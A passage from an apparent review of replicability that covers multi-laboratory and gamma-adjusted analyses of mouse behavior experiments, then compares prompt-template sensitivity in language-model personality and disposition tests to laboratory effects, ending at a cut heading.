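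Real collaborations also don't draw members at random. Laboratories that agree to work together may have trained the same people or use the same suppliers, so their average result could fail to reflect conditions common elsewhere.

This is consistent with the three trials, which tested whether one laboratory could imitate the differences between laboratories by varying a factor or two. The simulation tested the effect of including those differences directly in an experiment. The second approach has a large advantage because researchers don't need to know what the differences are.

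### Choosing methods that vary more

Usui, Macleod and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of variation suggests that embracing variability improves both replicability and generalizability*, looked for a way to get more variation without recruiting more laboratories. They gathered data on 1,318 groups of untreated rats from 778 stroke studies and compared how much the volume of dead brain tissue varied within each group, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). This averaged about 24 percent, but was 18 percent when researchers blocked an artery with a filament and 53 percent when strokes arose spontaneously. Other researchers had recommended the filament method because its results vary so little. Usui and colleagues recommend the more variable methods, so that treatments are tested on a wider range of strokes.

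They also checked whether treatments had more consistent effects across studies that used the more variable methods. The trend went in that direction but was not significant (P = 0.142). The analysis covered only seven methods, two of which contributed four and eight results, compared with 973 for the filament method.

Even a significant trend would have been hard to interpret. The measure of consistency compares the spread of results between studies with the spread expected from chance. A method that produces highly variable strokes increases the spread expected from chance, so studies can appear more consistent even if the treatment's true effect varies just as much between them. The F-ratios in the mouse experiments have the same weakness.

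Variation among animals is also a poor guide to how well a sample represents other conditions. Studies that used both sexes had a lower coefficient of variation (17 percent) than studies of only males or only females (both about 24 percent). Usui and colleagues found this counterintuitive and suspected that other differences between the studies were responsible. Choosing methods with a high coefficient of variation would have favored the single-sex studies, even though studies of both sexes cover more kinds of rat.

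The same team compared treated and untreated rats to find out which treatments work equally well for every animal. Cooling reduced the average damage most, by about 50 percent, but it also increased the coefficient of variation most, by about 60 percent. The team therefore called its effect the least consistent. However, the coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a lower mean raises it. With half the mean and 1.6 times the coefficient, the cooled rats had a standard deviation about 0.8 times that of the untreated rats, so they varied less in absolute terms. These figures measure differences between rats in the same group, not whether cooling works better in some laboratories than in others.

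### What several laboratories cost

Using several laboratories need not require more animals, but it takes more people and planning. The 2022 trial needed 12 experimenters and approval from authorities in two German states and a Swiss canton. The 2023 trial sent one experimenter to six animal facilities, and 16 of its 324 mice died or had to be killed before the end, several because of fighting. Jaric and colleagues also mention intellectual property, since a company or research group may not want to share an unpublished compound with other laboratories.

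Varying conditions within one laboratory avoids most of these drawbacks, but Karp points out that many biologists lack training in the designs and analyses it requires. Usui and colleagues also expect such experiments to need more animals.

Voelkl and colleagues recommend using several laboratories mainly for the last animal studies before a treatment goes to human trials, when a misleading result has serious consequences and researchers already know which comparison they want to make. They accept that organizing several laboratories may be impractical for early exploratory work. A 2026 tutorial, *Data Analysis Planning and Reporting for Confirmatory Multi‐Lab Preclinical Trials*, describes a similar role for these studies. Each laboratory follows a harmonized protocol, and the remaining differences between them provide the variation.

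Recent studies have used several laboratories without testing whether deliberate variation inside each one would help. Mundinger and colleagues recommend either multi-laboratory or heterogenized designs for insect research, but their experiments did not compare the two. In their study of mouse housing, Mallien and colleagues chose not to standardize some local conditions, so that the four sites would reflect real differences between laboratories.

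The housing study also illustrates how the extra effort can reveal differences between sites. The team measured breakdown products of a stress hormone in the mice's droppings. Mice that lived alone had significantly higher levels than grouped mice in four of the eight combinations of site and sex (males at Sites 1 and 4, and females at Sites 1 and 2). A varied experiment at Site 1 alone might have given a good average for that site, but it couldn't have shown that the result depended on the site.

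The value of adding laboratories depends on where the variation arises. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*, a 2025 review, covers a program in which three laboratories test whether chemical compounds lengthen the lives of small worms. Getting the laboratories to follow identical protocols took "monumental effort", according to the review. Differences between the laboratories now account for only 2 percent of the variation in the program's trials, while differences between repeated trials in the same laboratory account for 15 percent. For these worms, repeating a trial on another date therefore samples more of the variation than moving it to another laboratory. The mouse trials of 2022 and 2023 suggest that adding laboratories should take priority over repeating trials in studies of mouse behavior, at least until laboratories can align their conditions as closely as the worm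 laboratories did.

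## Adding laboratory variation to the error margin

Running an experiment in several laboratories samples the differences between them directly, but most researchers have only one laboratory. They can instead widen the error margin around their result to allow for how much a strain difference usually varies between laboratories. This takes no extra mice, but someone must already have measured that variation.

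### Laboratories as a random sample

In 2005 Neri Kafkafi, the statistician Yoav Benjamini and their colleagues proposed a new way to analyze experiments that several laboratories run together. The usual analysis treats the laboratories as a fixed set and tests whether two strains differ on average in those particular laboratories, comparing the difference with the variation among individual mice. Kafkafi and his colleagues treated the laboratories as a random sample of all those that might run the test. They would conclude that the strains differ in laboratories generally only if the difference was also large compared with the strain-by-laboratory interaction.

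Suppose six laboratories measure how much farther strain A travels than strain B, and get 8, 7, 6, 1, −1 and −6 meters, each with a standard error of 2.5 meters. The average is 2.5 meters. If the laboratories are a fixed set, the standard error of that average is 2.5 ÷ √6, or 1.0 meters, and the difference is significant at 2.4 standard errors from zero. If they are a random sample, the standard error comes from the spread of the six results, which have a standard deviation of 5.5 meters, so it is 5.5 ÷ √6, or 2.2 meters. The average is then only 1.1 standard errors from zero, and with six values it would need to be 2.6 to be significant.

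The six-laboratory trial of 2011 contains a real case much like this one. Kafkafi, Lahav and Benjamini (2014), in *What’s Always Wrong with my Mouse?*, reanalyzed how far C57BL/6 and DBA/2 mice moved in the elevated zero maze. C57BL/6 mice moved significantly farther when laboratories were treated as fixed (P < 0.05), but not when they were treated as random (P = 0.47). In the individual laboratories, C57BL/6 mice had moved significantly farther in three and DBA/2 mice in one.

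Such contradictions occurred in 30 percent of the measures for which only the fixed analysis found a strain difference, and in none of those for which both analyses did. In the trial's heterogenized experiments, the figures were 40 percent and zero. The method itself partly produces this difference, because significant results in opposite directions increase the spread against which the random analysis tests a strain difference. The comparison doesn't test whether the random analysis can predict results in a seventh laboratory.

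The random analysis also does not penalize precise measurements. Researchers often call a behavior unreplicable if its strain-by-laboratory interaction is significant. With 16 mice per strain and a τ of half a standard deviation, the F-ratio for that interaction averages about 3. If better equipment halved the standard deviation among mice, the F-ratio would rise to about 9. The behavior would look less replicable even though the true strain difference in every laboratory was unchanged.

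### Measures that separate the strains

Kafkafi and his colleagues also wanted to redesign the measurements so that differences between strains would stand out more from the variation among mice and between laboratories. In 2005 they compared eight inbred strains in three laboratories, using round arenas about 250 cm across instead of the usual boxes of about 40 cm. All three laboratories used the same video tracking, and software smoothed each mouse's path and divided it into segments.

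Smoothing matters because tracking systems make small errors in locating the mouse, and these add up when software calculates the total distance traveled. *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* (Jaljuli, Kafkafi and colleagues, 2023) cites an example from earlier work in which an anesthetized animal appeared to travel several tens of meters because its recorded position had not been properly smoothed. The same errors did not affect its measured time in the center. Laboratories with different cameras and settings could therefore report different distances even if their mice behaved identically.

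In the 2005 experiment, distance and center time were highly replicable. The scatter among mice and the interaction were considerably smaller, relative to the size of the measurements, than in the small arenas Jaljuli and her colleagues used later. The arena, tracking and software all differed between these experiments, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Adjusting one laboratory's result

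A single laboratory can't measure its own departure from the average strain difference, but it can widen its error margin using an estimate of how large such departures usually are. Kafkafi, Golani, Würbel and colleagues (2017) introduced this adjustment in *Addressing reproducibility in single-laboratory phenotyping experiments*. They used data from a closely coordinated program in several laboratories to estimate the standard deviation of the interaction between strain and laboratory for each measure, then widened the error margins of those same laboratories, one at a time.

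Jaljuli and colleagues replaced that standard deviation with a ratio, γ (gamma):

γ = standard deviation of the interaction ÷ standard deviation among mice in the same group

The ratio of the interaction to the scatter among mice has no units, so it can transfer between a laboratory that measures distance in inches and others that use centimeters. It can also transfer between laboratories that define the "center" of an arena slightly differently, provided that the interaction and the scatter grow or shrink in proportion.

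The adjusted test divides the observed strain difference by a larger standard error:

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 2γ²)

Here s is the standard deviation among mice of the same strain in the new experiment, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of mice in the two strains. The first two terms are those of an ordinary t test. γ² is multiplied by 2 because each strain has its own interaction with the laboratory, and both affect the difference between the strains. In the notation of the earlier model, 2γ² is τ² divided by the variance among mice.

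Suppose a laboratory tests 16 mice from each of strains A and B and finds a difference of 0.8, with s = 1 and 2γ² = 0.25 (so γ is about 0.35). The ordinary standard error is √0.125, or 0.35, so the difference is 2.26 standard errors from zero, above the usual threshold of about 2. The adjusted standard error is √(0.125 + 0.25), or 0.61, so the difference is 1.31 standard errors from zero. The estimate is still 0.8, but its 95 percent confidence interval widens from (0.11, 1.49) to (−0.40, 2.00). The laboratory can claim a difference under its own conditions, but it can't rule out that the strains are equal, on average, elsewhere.

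As in the earlier model, using more mice can't reduce the term for variation between laboratories, so the standard error in this example never falls below 0.5. The table shows how large a strain difference must be to be statistically significant, in standard deviations among mice, if γ is known exactly.

| γ | 16 mice per strain | Unlimited mice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary test) | 0.69 | 0 |
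| 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.57 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 2.77 |

If the strains truly differ by 1 standard deviation on average and γ is 0.35, a single laboratory with 16 mice per strain has about a 37 percent chance of a significant adjusted result. Unlimited mice would raise that chance to only 52 percent. Splitting the 16 mice per strain among four laboratories would raise it from 37 to 64 percent.

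In practice γ is an estimate, so the test uses a higher threshold. If γ were estimated from three laboratories that had each tested six strains, the threshold in the example would be about 2.1 standard errors. If each had tested only two strains, it would be about 2.7.

### A test on 152 published comparisons

Jaljuli and her colleagues tested whether the method would also work for unrelated laboratories outside a coordinated program. They took 152 comparisons between strains from five studies in the Mouse Phenome Database, a public archive, and repeated them in three laboratories. The comparisons covered body weight, grip strength, distance traveled and time spent in the center in the open-field test, and how long mice hung motionless when suspended by the tail.

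One laboratory was at the Jackson Laboratory in the United States and two were at Tel Aviv University. The two in Tel Aviv belonged to different faculties and had separate buildings, technicians and schedules, which the team deliberately did not coordinate. The laboratories used six inbred strains, except that the Jackson experiment lacked one, and planned for at least ten mice per group. Half of the males drank water containing fluoxetine, an antidepressant.

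The team called a difference replicable if it was significant in an analysis of the new data that treated the three laboratories as a random sample. By this standard, 53 of the 152 differences were replicable and 99 were not. The team then checked which of the 152 had been significant in the original studies, with and without the adjustment. They also tried a simpler remedy, leaving out γ and lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005.

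| Significant in the original study | Ordinary test | Adjusted with γ | Threshold of 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of the 99 non-replicable differences | 59 (60%) | 12 (12%) | 24 (24%) |
| Of the 53 replicable differences | 46 (87%) | 35 (66%) | 38 (72%) |

The original studies reported 105 significant differences, of which 59 (56 percent) failed to replicate. After the adjustment, 47 remained significant, of which 12 (26 percent) failed to replicate. The adjustment thus removed 47 findings that did not replicate, but also 11 that did.

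The 56 percent is not a failure rate for mouse research in general, because Jaljuli and colleagues deliberately chose studies with many significant findings, the only kind that could lose significance. They caution that such a rate depends on the design of the original experiments. The 152 comparisons also overlap. Six strains form 15 pairs, and each strain belongs to five of them, so one group of unusual mice in one laboratory could change the results of several comparisons.

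A bigger weakness is that the team used results from the three new laboratories both to estimate γ and to judge which findings were replicable. If strain differences happened to vary a lot among these three, γ would be large and many findings would count as non-replicable, so the adjustment would look successful because it removed them. The team therefore repeated the analysis, for the 92 comparisons where this was possible, with γ from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, whose laboratories had taken no part in the original studies or the new experiment.

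| Significant in the original study | Ordinary test | γ from the consortium | γ from the three new laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of the 59 non-replicable differences | 51% | 24% | 10% |
| Of the 33 replicable differences | 91% | 88% | 61% |

The consortium's γ improved the published results considerably, removing 16 non-replicable findings and only one replicable one. The larger γ from the new laboratories removed about eight more non-replicable findings but also about nine more replicable ones, so the extra strictness mostly replaced false positives with false negatives.

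### Where γ comes from

The Mouse Phenome Database offers the adjustment as a free online tool. According to the database's *Replicability analysis*, a researcher first selects at least three earlier sets of measurements of the same behavior, each from a different laboratory. The protocols may differ somewhat, for example in arena size. The researcher then enters the new data, or just the mean, standard deviation and number of mice for each strain. According to *Mouse Phenome Database*, an article about the database, the tool gives the adjusted P values and confidence intervals alongside the ordinary ones.

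The tool can run with data from three laboratories, but three are too few to estimate γ precisely. Even if each had measured six strains without error, an estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.35 to 0.9. With two strains, the range would be about 0.26 to 3. Researchers also choose the reference laboratories themselves, and someone who picked three that happened to agree would get a small γ and a more impressive result.

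A wrong γ can cause false positives or hide real differences. In the example with a true γ of 0.35 and 16 mice per strain, the adjusted test would give a false positive in 5 percent of laboratories if the strains were equal. Using half the correct γ would raise that rate to 17 percent. Using twice the correct γ would nearly eliminate false positives, but it would cut the chance of detecting a true average difference of 2 standard deviations from about 90 percent to 45 percent.

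The choice of reference laboratories matters because those that share a protocol tend to have a smaller γ. As expected, the consortium's values were generally lower than those from the three new laboratories, which were uncoordinated. For open-field distance, the interaction in the 1999 experiment corresponds to a γ of only about 0.3, and those laboratories had matched nearly everything they could. In the three uncoordinated laboratories, γ was about 1 for a 10-minute session and higher for 20 minutes. An adjustment based on closely matched laboratories therefore allows for too little variation if the next laboratory will use its own protocol.

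A subtler problem is that standardization within the new laboratory can make the allowance for other laboratories too small. The adjustment multiplies γ by the new laboratory's own scatter, so halving the scatter also halves the allowance. But if stricter housing makes the mice more alike without changing how the strain difference varies between laboratories, the allowance should stay the same. In the running example, the rate of false positives would rise from 5 to 26 percent. Because γ is a ratio, it can be applied across laboratories that measure in different units, but this leaves the adjustment open to the problem Würbel described. The 2017 method used the interaction's own standard deviation, which would avoid this problem as long as the laboratories measured in the same units.

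The value of γ differs between behaviors, and sometimes in ways that would be hard to guess:

- **Body weight** varied little among females of the same strain, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 g. The interaction was 0.8 g, so γ was 0.57.
- **Immobility in the tail test** varied a great deal among mice, and the laboratories' average scores were far apart, partly because one used a force sensor and the others used video. But those shifts mostly affected all strains alike, and γ was close to that for body weight.
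- **Center time** in the open field had about half the γ of distance traveled, although both came from the same sessions.

These differences are the main argument for using γ instead of a uniformly stricter threshold. A P value of 0.01 for distance deserves more doubt than the same P value for center time, but a threshold of 0.005 treats them alike. In the 152 comparisons, the stricter threshold accepted twice as many non-replicable findings as γ did, and three more replicable ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team tried only one stricter threshold, and one slightly below 0.005 might have performed more like γ.

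A low γ alone doesn't make a measure good. In the large arenas of 2005, γ was still about 0.7, more than twice the figure for distance in 1999, because better tracking had reduced the scatter among mice as well as the interaction. Halving both leaves γ unchanged but doubles the ratio of a given strain difference to its standard error.

### New strains and new drugs

The adjustment uses one γ for all pairs of strains. Jaljuli and colleagues found that the high values for distance were not due to any single strain, laboratory, sex or treatment, which gives some support to using a single γ. But all six of their strains were inbred, and geneticists would most like to use the method on knockouts. A knockout shares nearly all its genes with its background strain, so the two may react to a new laboratory more similarly than two unrelated strains do. A γ from inbred strains would then be too large.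 But the effect of the missing 5-HT1B receptor seemed to change between laboratories in 1999, so it wouldn't be safe to assume that γ is zero for knockouts.

It is less certain whether γ applies to drug experiments. The team says in one passage that γ was only 5 percent larger in mice on fluoxetine than in untreated mice, but in another that it tended to be smaller in the treated mice. Both passages concern differences between strains, whereas researchers testing a drug usually want to know how much it changes behavior, or whether it changes one strain more than another. To answer the second question, they must compare four groups (each strain with and without the drug), so the formula needs a γ specific to that comparison and adds 4γ² instead of 2γ².

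There were too few replicable drug effects to test the adjustment properly. Of 63 comparisons involving the effect of fluoxetine, only 13 were replicable. The original study had detected three of these, and one remained significant after the adjustment. Among the 50 that were not replicable, the number of significant results fell from four to one.

The same fluoxetine study had covered 30 strains, which allowed 1,305 comparisons of the drug's effect between strains. Of these, 276 were significant under the ordinary test, and 204 of those were no longer significant after the adjustment. The new experiment did not include most of the 30 strains, so nobody can say how many of the 204 findings were correctly rejected.

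### Is the adjustment too strict?

The adjustment removed almost a quarter of the replicable findings that the original studies had made (11 of 46), and the true loss may be larger. "Non-replicable" means only that a difference was not significant across three laboratories, and a comparison across so few can easily miss a real difference. With ten mice per strain in each laboratory and a γ of 1, as for distance traveled, the average difference would have to reach about 1.9 standard deviations to be significant. Some of the 99 "non-replicable" differences are therefore probably real, yet rejecting them counts as a success for the adjustment. Jaljuli and colleagues acknowledge that such findings may still replicate in a future study.

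How much this matters depends on how the result will be used. If a laboratory is screening many genes and will retest the promising ones, missing a real effect may be worse than following a false lead. The false lead is far worse if a company is about to base a clinical trial on one laboratory's result. The same γ can suit both cases only if the researchers also choose a significance threshold suited to each.

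Jaljuli and her colleagues recommend reporting the adjusted result alongside the ordinary one, so readers can still see a difference that fails the stricter test. Failing that test does not show that the strains are the same. Someone still has to test the mice in another laboratory to find out whether the difference holds elsewhere.

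## Language model disposition scores when the prompt template changes

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar problem, even though two researchers can test the same model. Researchers often want to compare how agreeable, cautious or domineering models are, since these traits could affect the models' advice. They use a disposition test, a set of questions or tasks that yields a score for a trait. They present each question in a prompt template, which fixes the wording of the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. If another template would give different scores, a result from one template has the same weakness as a result from one mouse laboratory.

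### From questionnaire item to trait score

Most of these tests use questionnaires written for people. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements that measure openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researcher inserts a statement into the template, which asks the model for an answer on a scale, often from 1 to 5. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, put a single statement in each request, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. In other studies, the model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation.

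The model can write its answer as a number, which software then reads. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities the model gives each option as the next piece of text, and count the most probable option as the answer.

Written answers also depend on a setting called temperature. At zero the model continues with the most probable text, so it should give the same answer every time. At higher settings the choice is partly random, and the researcher can sample several answers. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a temperature of zero only hides the model's uncertainty. If a model gives 4 a 51 percent probability and 3 a 49 percent probability, it will answer 4 every time.

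To score a trait, the researcher averages the answers to its statements, after reversing the answers to statements that describe its opposite. On a five-point scale, a reversed answer is 6 minus the original. A model that answers 4 to "is talkative" and 2 to "tends to be quiet", which reverses to 4, gets an extraversion score of 4. Some replies contain no usable number. Plisiecki and colleagues treated these as missing, and they made up about 7 percent of the answers in their main condition.

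### One item in two templates

Here is one item in two prompt templates from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), without the short self-descriptions that preceded it.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Evaluating the statement | Thinking about the statement |
| Item | "I see myself as someone who is talkative" | "I see myself as someone who is talkative" |
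| Request | Rate how accurately this describes you | Rate your agreement |
| Lowest answer | 1 = very inaccurate | A = strongly disagree |
| Middle answer | 3 = neither accurate nor inaccurate | C = neither agree nor disagree |
| Highest answer | 5 = very accurate | E = strongly agree |

Most people would read these as the same question, but a language model might answer them differently because it could be more likely to produce some letters or numbers than others, whatever they stand for. The order of the options can matter too. The template in *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) uses a lettered scale running the other way, from A for agree to G for disagree. A model that tended to choose A would score as quiet with Template 2 and talkative with this one.

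The scores below are invented to illustrate how a tendency to choose the first option could affect a comparison. If both models answered based on content alone, Model A would average 4.0 on the statements and Model B 3.8. But Model A chooses whichever option comes first in a fifth of its answers.

| | Lowest option first | Highest option first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Model B, with the same leaning | 3.2 | 4.0 |
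| Model B, without it | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If both models have the leaning, reversing the options raises both scores by 0.8 and Model A still scores higher. This is a template shift, the counterpart of a laboratory effect in mice. If only Model A has the leaning, it scores as less extraverted than Model B in one template and more extraverted in the other. This is a template-by-model interaction, the counterpart of a strain-by-laboratory interaction.

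Reversed statements can remove this distortion. If half the statements describe the opposite trait, choosing the first option lowers the score on one half and raises it on the other, so Model A gets 3.8 with the options in either order. Reversed statements don't help if a model reacts differently to "accurate" and "agree".

### Why one template resembles one laboratory

A test with one template gives every model the same wording, just as a standardized laboratory gives every strain the same cage. Adding statements or repeated samples makes the result more precise, as adding mice does in one laboratory, but doesn't show whether it would hold with other templates. Suppose Model A scores 0.2 points higher than Model B on average over all reasonable templates, and the true difference varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the standard error is 0.1, about 11 percent of templates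 will give a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction. Using four times as many statements would halve the standard error and raise that figure to 16 percent.

In Messing's simulations of tests that use language models as raters, the usual 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because the error due to the choice of prompt and rating model did not shrink. In his analyses of safety and ideology ratings, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than ones that accounted for these choices.

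Repeating a test in the same template can be falsely reassuring. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven questionnaires on personality and moral attitudes. They ran each questionnaire five times in English and five times in Chinese, with standardized instructions. A model's repeated runs were far more similar to one another than to other models' runs, and the researchers could identify a model from its answers.

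That result shows the models did differ under those instructions, but it is like a laboratory finding the same strain differences again a week later. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of such research in psychology, warns that repeated questioning may only reveal which features of the prompt trigger consistent answers, and calls this "prompt archaeology".

### How much one model's answers vary

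*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on prompt sensitivity. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli noted that personality scores are sensitive to the prompt, and Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that prompts with the same meaning could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Researchers have since tested far more models and tried to separate the causes.

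Tosato and colleagues gave 23 open models the Big Five Inventory and a 27-statement test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They used 250 random question orders and also tried 100 paraphrases of each statement. They kept the instructions fixed and set the temperature to zero to keep chance out of the answers. Even in Llama 3.1 405B, the only model in this comparison with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

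It is unclear how much trait scores would move. Each trait has about nine statements, so a trait score would have a standard deviation of 0.3 ÷ √9, or 0.1, if the answers varied independently, and 0.3 if they all rose and fell together. A standard deviation of 0.1 would matter only when comparing models with nearly equal scores.

A researcher can also avoid the effect of question order by putting each question in a separate conversation, so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. Without those answers, models with fewer than 50 billion parameters varied much less, but the four larger ones varied more. As with those larger models, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found in *CAPE* that conversation history made answers more consistent in the seven models they tested.

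Paraphrasing is harder to avoid, since every statement needs some wording. In the four larger models, it produced significantly more variation than reordering did. Two of the researchers checked and improved the paraphrases, but some may still have differed slightly in meaning, which would make different answers reasonable.

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of measuring personality in three models. When the prompt changed, questionnaire scores varied most, and scores from the paper's own method, which measures traits from the model's internal activity, varied least. Rewriting the questions seemed to change scores more than altering a single line that assigned the model a role, so the amount of rewording probably matters.

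Both studies measured variation within each model. They did not separate template shifts common to all models from template-by-model interactions, so they can't show how often a change in wording would reverse a comparison between two models. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) defines prompt sensitivity as the share of statements for which three templates fail to produce the same answer, and this measure has the same limitation. If one template raised every model's answers by one point, the measure would reach its maximum even though the models would stay in the same order.

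### Whether the comparison between models changes

Shao and colleagues' two languages give some evidence of both effects. Every model left more questions unanswered in English than in Chinese, but by very different amounts:

| Share of questions without a valid answer | English | Chinese | Drop, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.9% | 30.7% | 14.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.1% | 6.5% | 27.6 |
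| Average of all nine models | 17.2% | 9.5% | 7.7 |

The drop that all models share is like a template shift. Kimi-K2's extra drop is an interaction between model and language, and it widens the gap between Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 11 percentage points in English to 24 in Chinese. Unanswered questions can also distort trait scores. If a score averages only the answered statements, two models that skip different statements are scored on different sets of statements.

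The trait scores themselves followed a similar pattern. When answering in Chinese, models tended to score higher on loyalty and respect for authority and lower on agreeableness. The change was smallest for GPT-5.4 and larger for Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemini models. Translation is a bigger change than switching from Template 1 to Template 2, though, and bilingual people might also answer differently in each language.

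Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires under different instructions. The neutral instructions didn't specify who should answer, while another set asked for the answers of a typical human. For each statement, the team divided the variance between models under the neutral instructions by the variance under the human ones. If the change in instructions had shifted every model's score by the same amount, each ratio would have been about 1, because a uniform shift doesn't change the variance. The ratios were highest for statements on topics such as mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, where the models differed much more under the neutral instructions.

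These ratios indicate an interaction, but chance contributed to every variance because the team recorded only one answer per model and statement, at a temperature of 1. The human instructions could also have produced a high ratio by drawing all the scores closer together without changing the models' order. And the two sets of instructions obviously ask for different things. The study is useful here mainly because it suggests why models react differently. They seem to vary in how readily they endorse statements about having experiences, and instructions that make this issue irrelevant remove some of the differences between them.

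Messing measured shifts and interactions separately, but in models that rate text rather than describe themselves. Three models judged 141 replies in a safety benchmark, using several wordings of the rating prompt. The wording alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance in the average rating, while the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4 percent. So rewording the prompt hardly changed how strict the judges were overall, but it changed how strict they were relative to one another. Measuring only the template shift would have missed this effect. Messing kept the answer format the same, so the figures exclude the effect of changes such as switching from numbers to letters.

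The interaction between prompt and model is not always larger. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies and found that prompts explained little of the variance, even when their interactions with the models were included. It did not test dispositions either.

Some researchers instead compare versions of one model, much as others compare treated and untreated mice. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested models after further training on collections of opinions, using five templates that differed in framing, option labels or option order. The scores depended somewhat on the template, but the amplification of values the study had found was still visible under multiple templates. Three other models' answers also depended on option order, so the extra training was not the only cause of this sensitivity.

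Rankings can stay nearly the same when a prompt is reworded. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to compare 15 countries in pairs on various traits, then repeated the comparisons with alternative wording. The two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.985, where 1 means identical order. Rewording moved countries by an average of 0.36 places. Changing the deployment context, the setting in which the model supposedly works, moved them by an average of 1.03 places on subjective traits. Because one model ranked countries, the results are weak evidence about whether rewording would change the order of several models.

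### A favorable result across 1,250 prompts

*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) is the best-known evidence in favor of personality tests for language models. The study gave 18 models the Big Five Inventory and a 300-statement questionnaire, using 1,250 prompts that combined 50 short self-descriptions, such as one about liking to remodel homes, with various instructions and answer scales. Scores were reliable for larger models and those trained to follow instructions, and the two questionnaires' scores for each trait matched more closely in these models.

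But "reliable" here means that statements about the same trait rose and fell together from one prompt to the next. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k statements with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose changing the prompt moves the answers to all nine agreeableness statements together, and this shared movement accounts for half the variance of each answer. Then r is 0.5 and alpha is 0.90, which researchers normally consider very good, yet the agreeableness score would change considerably from prompt to prompt. If the prompt had no effect on agreeableness and each answer varied only at random, alpha would be near zero.

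The design treats the 1,250 prompts somewhat like 1,250 people, whose scores ought to differ. Some of that variation is intended, because a model's answers should change with the self-description it is told to match. But alpha doesn't separate the effect of the self-description from the effect of the answer scale. The study is therefore good evidence that some models answer coherently within a given prompt, but much weaker evidence that a model would keep its score, or its rank among other models, in another template.

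The coherence may also arise because the wording of established questionnaires appears in the models' training data. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that statements about the same trait received similar scores only in those questionnaires.

### When the scoring is at fault

A score can also change with the template because the researcher misreads the answer. *LMLPA* (2024) reports GPT-4-Turbo's answers when asked to what extent it produced disrespectful text. With the options in their normal order, its answer began "I never generate text that could be perceived as disrespectful". With the order reversed, it began "I always strive to generate text that is respectful". A program that looked only for "never" or "always" would record opposite answers, although both sentences mean nearly the same thing.

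Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this kind of error explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models with 12 templates on six sets of questions that have correct answers. They scored multiple-choice questions the conventional way, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. They also let each model write a full answer and had another model judge whether it matched the correct one. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the models' rankings under one template and their rankings under another.

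| Question set | Conventional scoring, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On ARC-Challenge, the conventional scoring method produced an apparently large template-by-model interaction, but nearly all of it disappeared when a judge read the answers. The same problem may explain an earlier finding that changing the option labels on these questions from letters to numbers reversed the order of four models. The problem was crude scoring rather than the lack of a judge. For mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave a rank agreement of 0.96, the same as the judge's.

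Scoring doesn't explain all of the differences between templates. On GPQA Diamond, the same four models' rankings under different templates still agreed only moderately when a judge read the answers. When people checked a sample of one model's answers, only 52 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, compared with 73 percent for the six question sets together.

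The last column also makes the rankings look more stable than they would be among similar models. The three additional models were commercial and scored 94 percent or more on ARC-Challenge, while the other four scored 83 to 90 percent. A change of template is less likely to reverse gaps that wide, just as a change of laboratory is less likely to reverse a large difference between strains. On the same questions, Llama-3.1 and Mistral were less than one percentage point apart, and each varied by about a point between templates, so their order could easily reverse.

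The objection applies more to some disposition tests than to others, depending on how researchers collect the answers. It is a serious concern for tests that compare the probabilities of "1" and "5", as Serapio-García and colleagues did, or that search a written reply for keywords. It is less convincing for the study by Tosato and colleagues, in which models had to return a single digit. Their software could read several answer formats, and they discarded the whole run if any answer was invalid. If a model answers 4 in one question order and 3 in another, the software probably hasn't misread it.

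Using a judge also adds a source of error. In Messing's safety data, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, far more than anything about the prompt. A disposition test has no correct answers, so the judge can be checked only where people have rated the same replies.

### Larger and newer models

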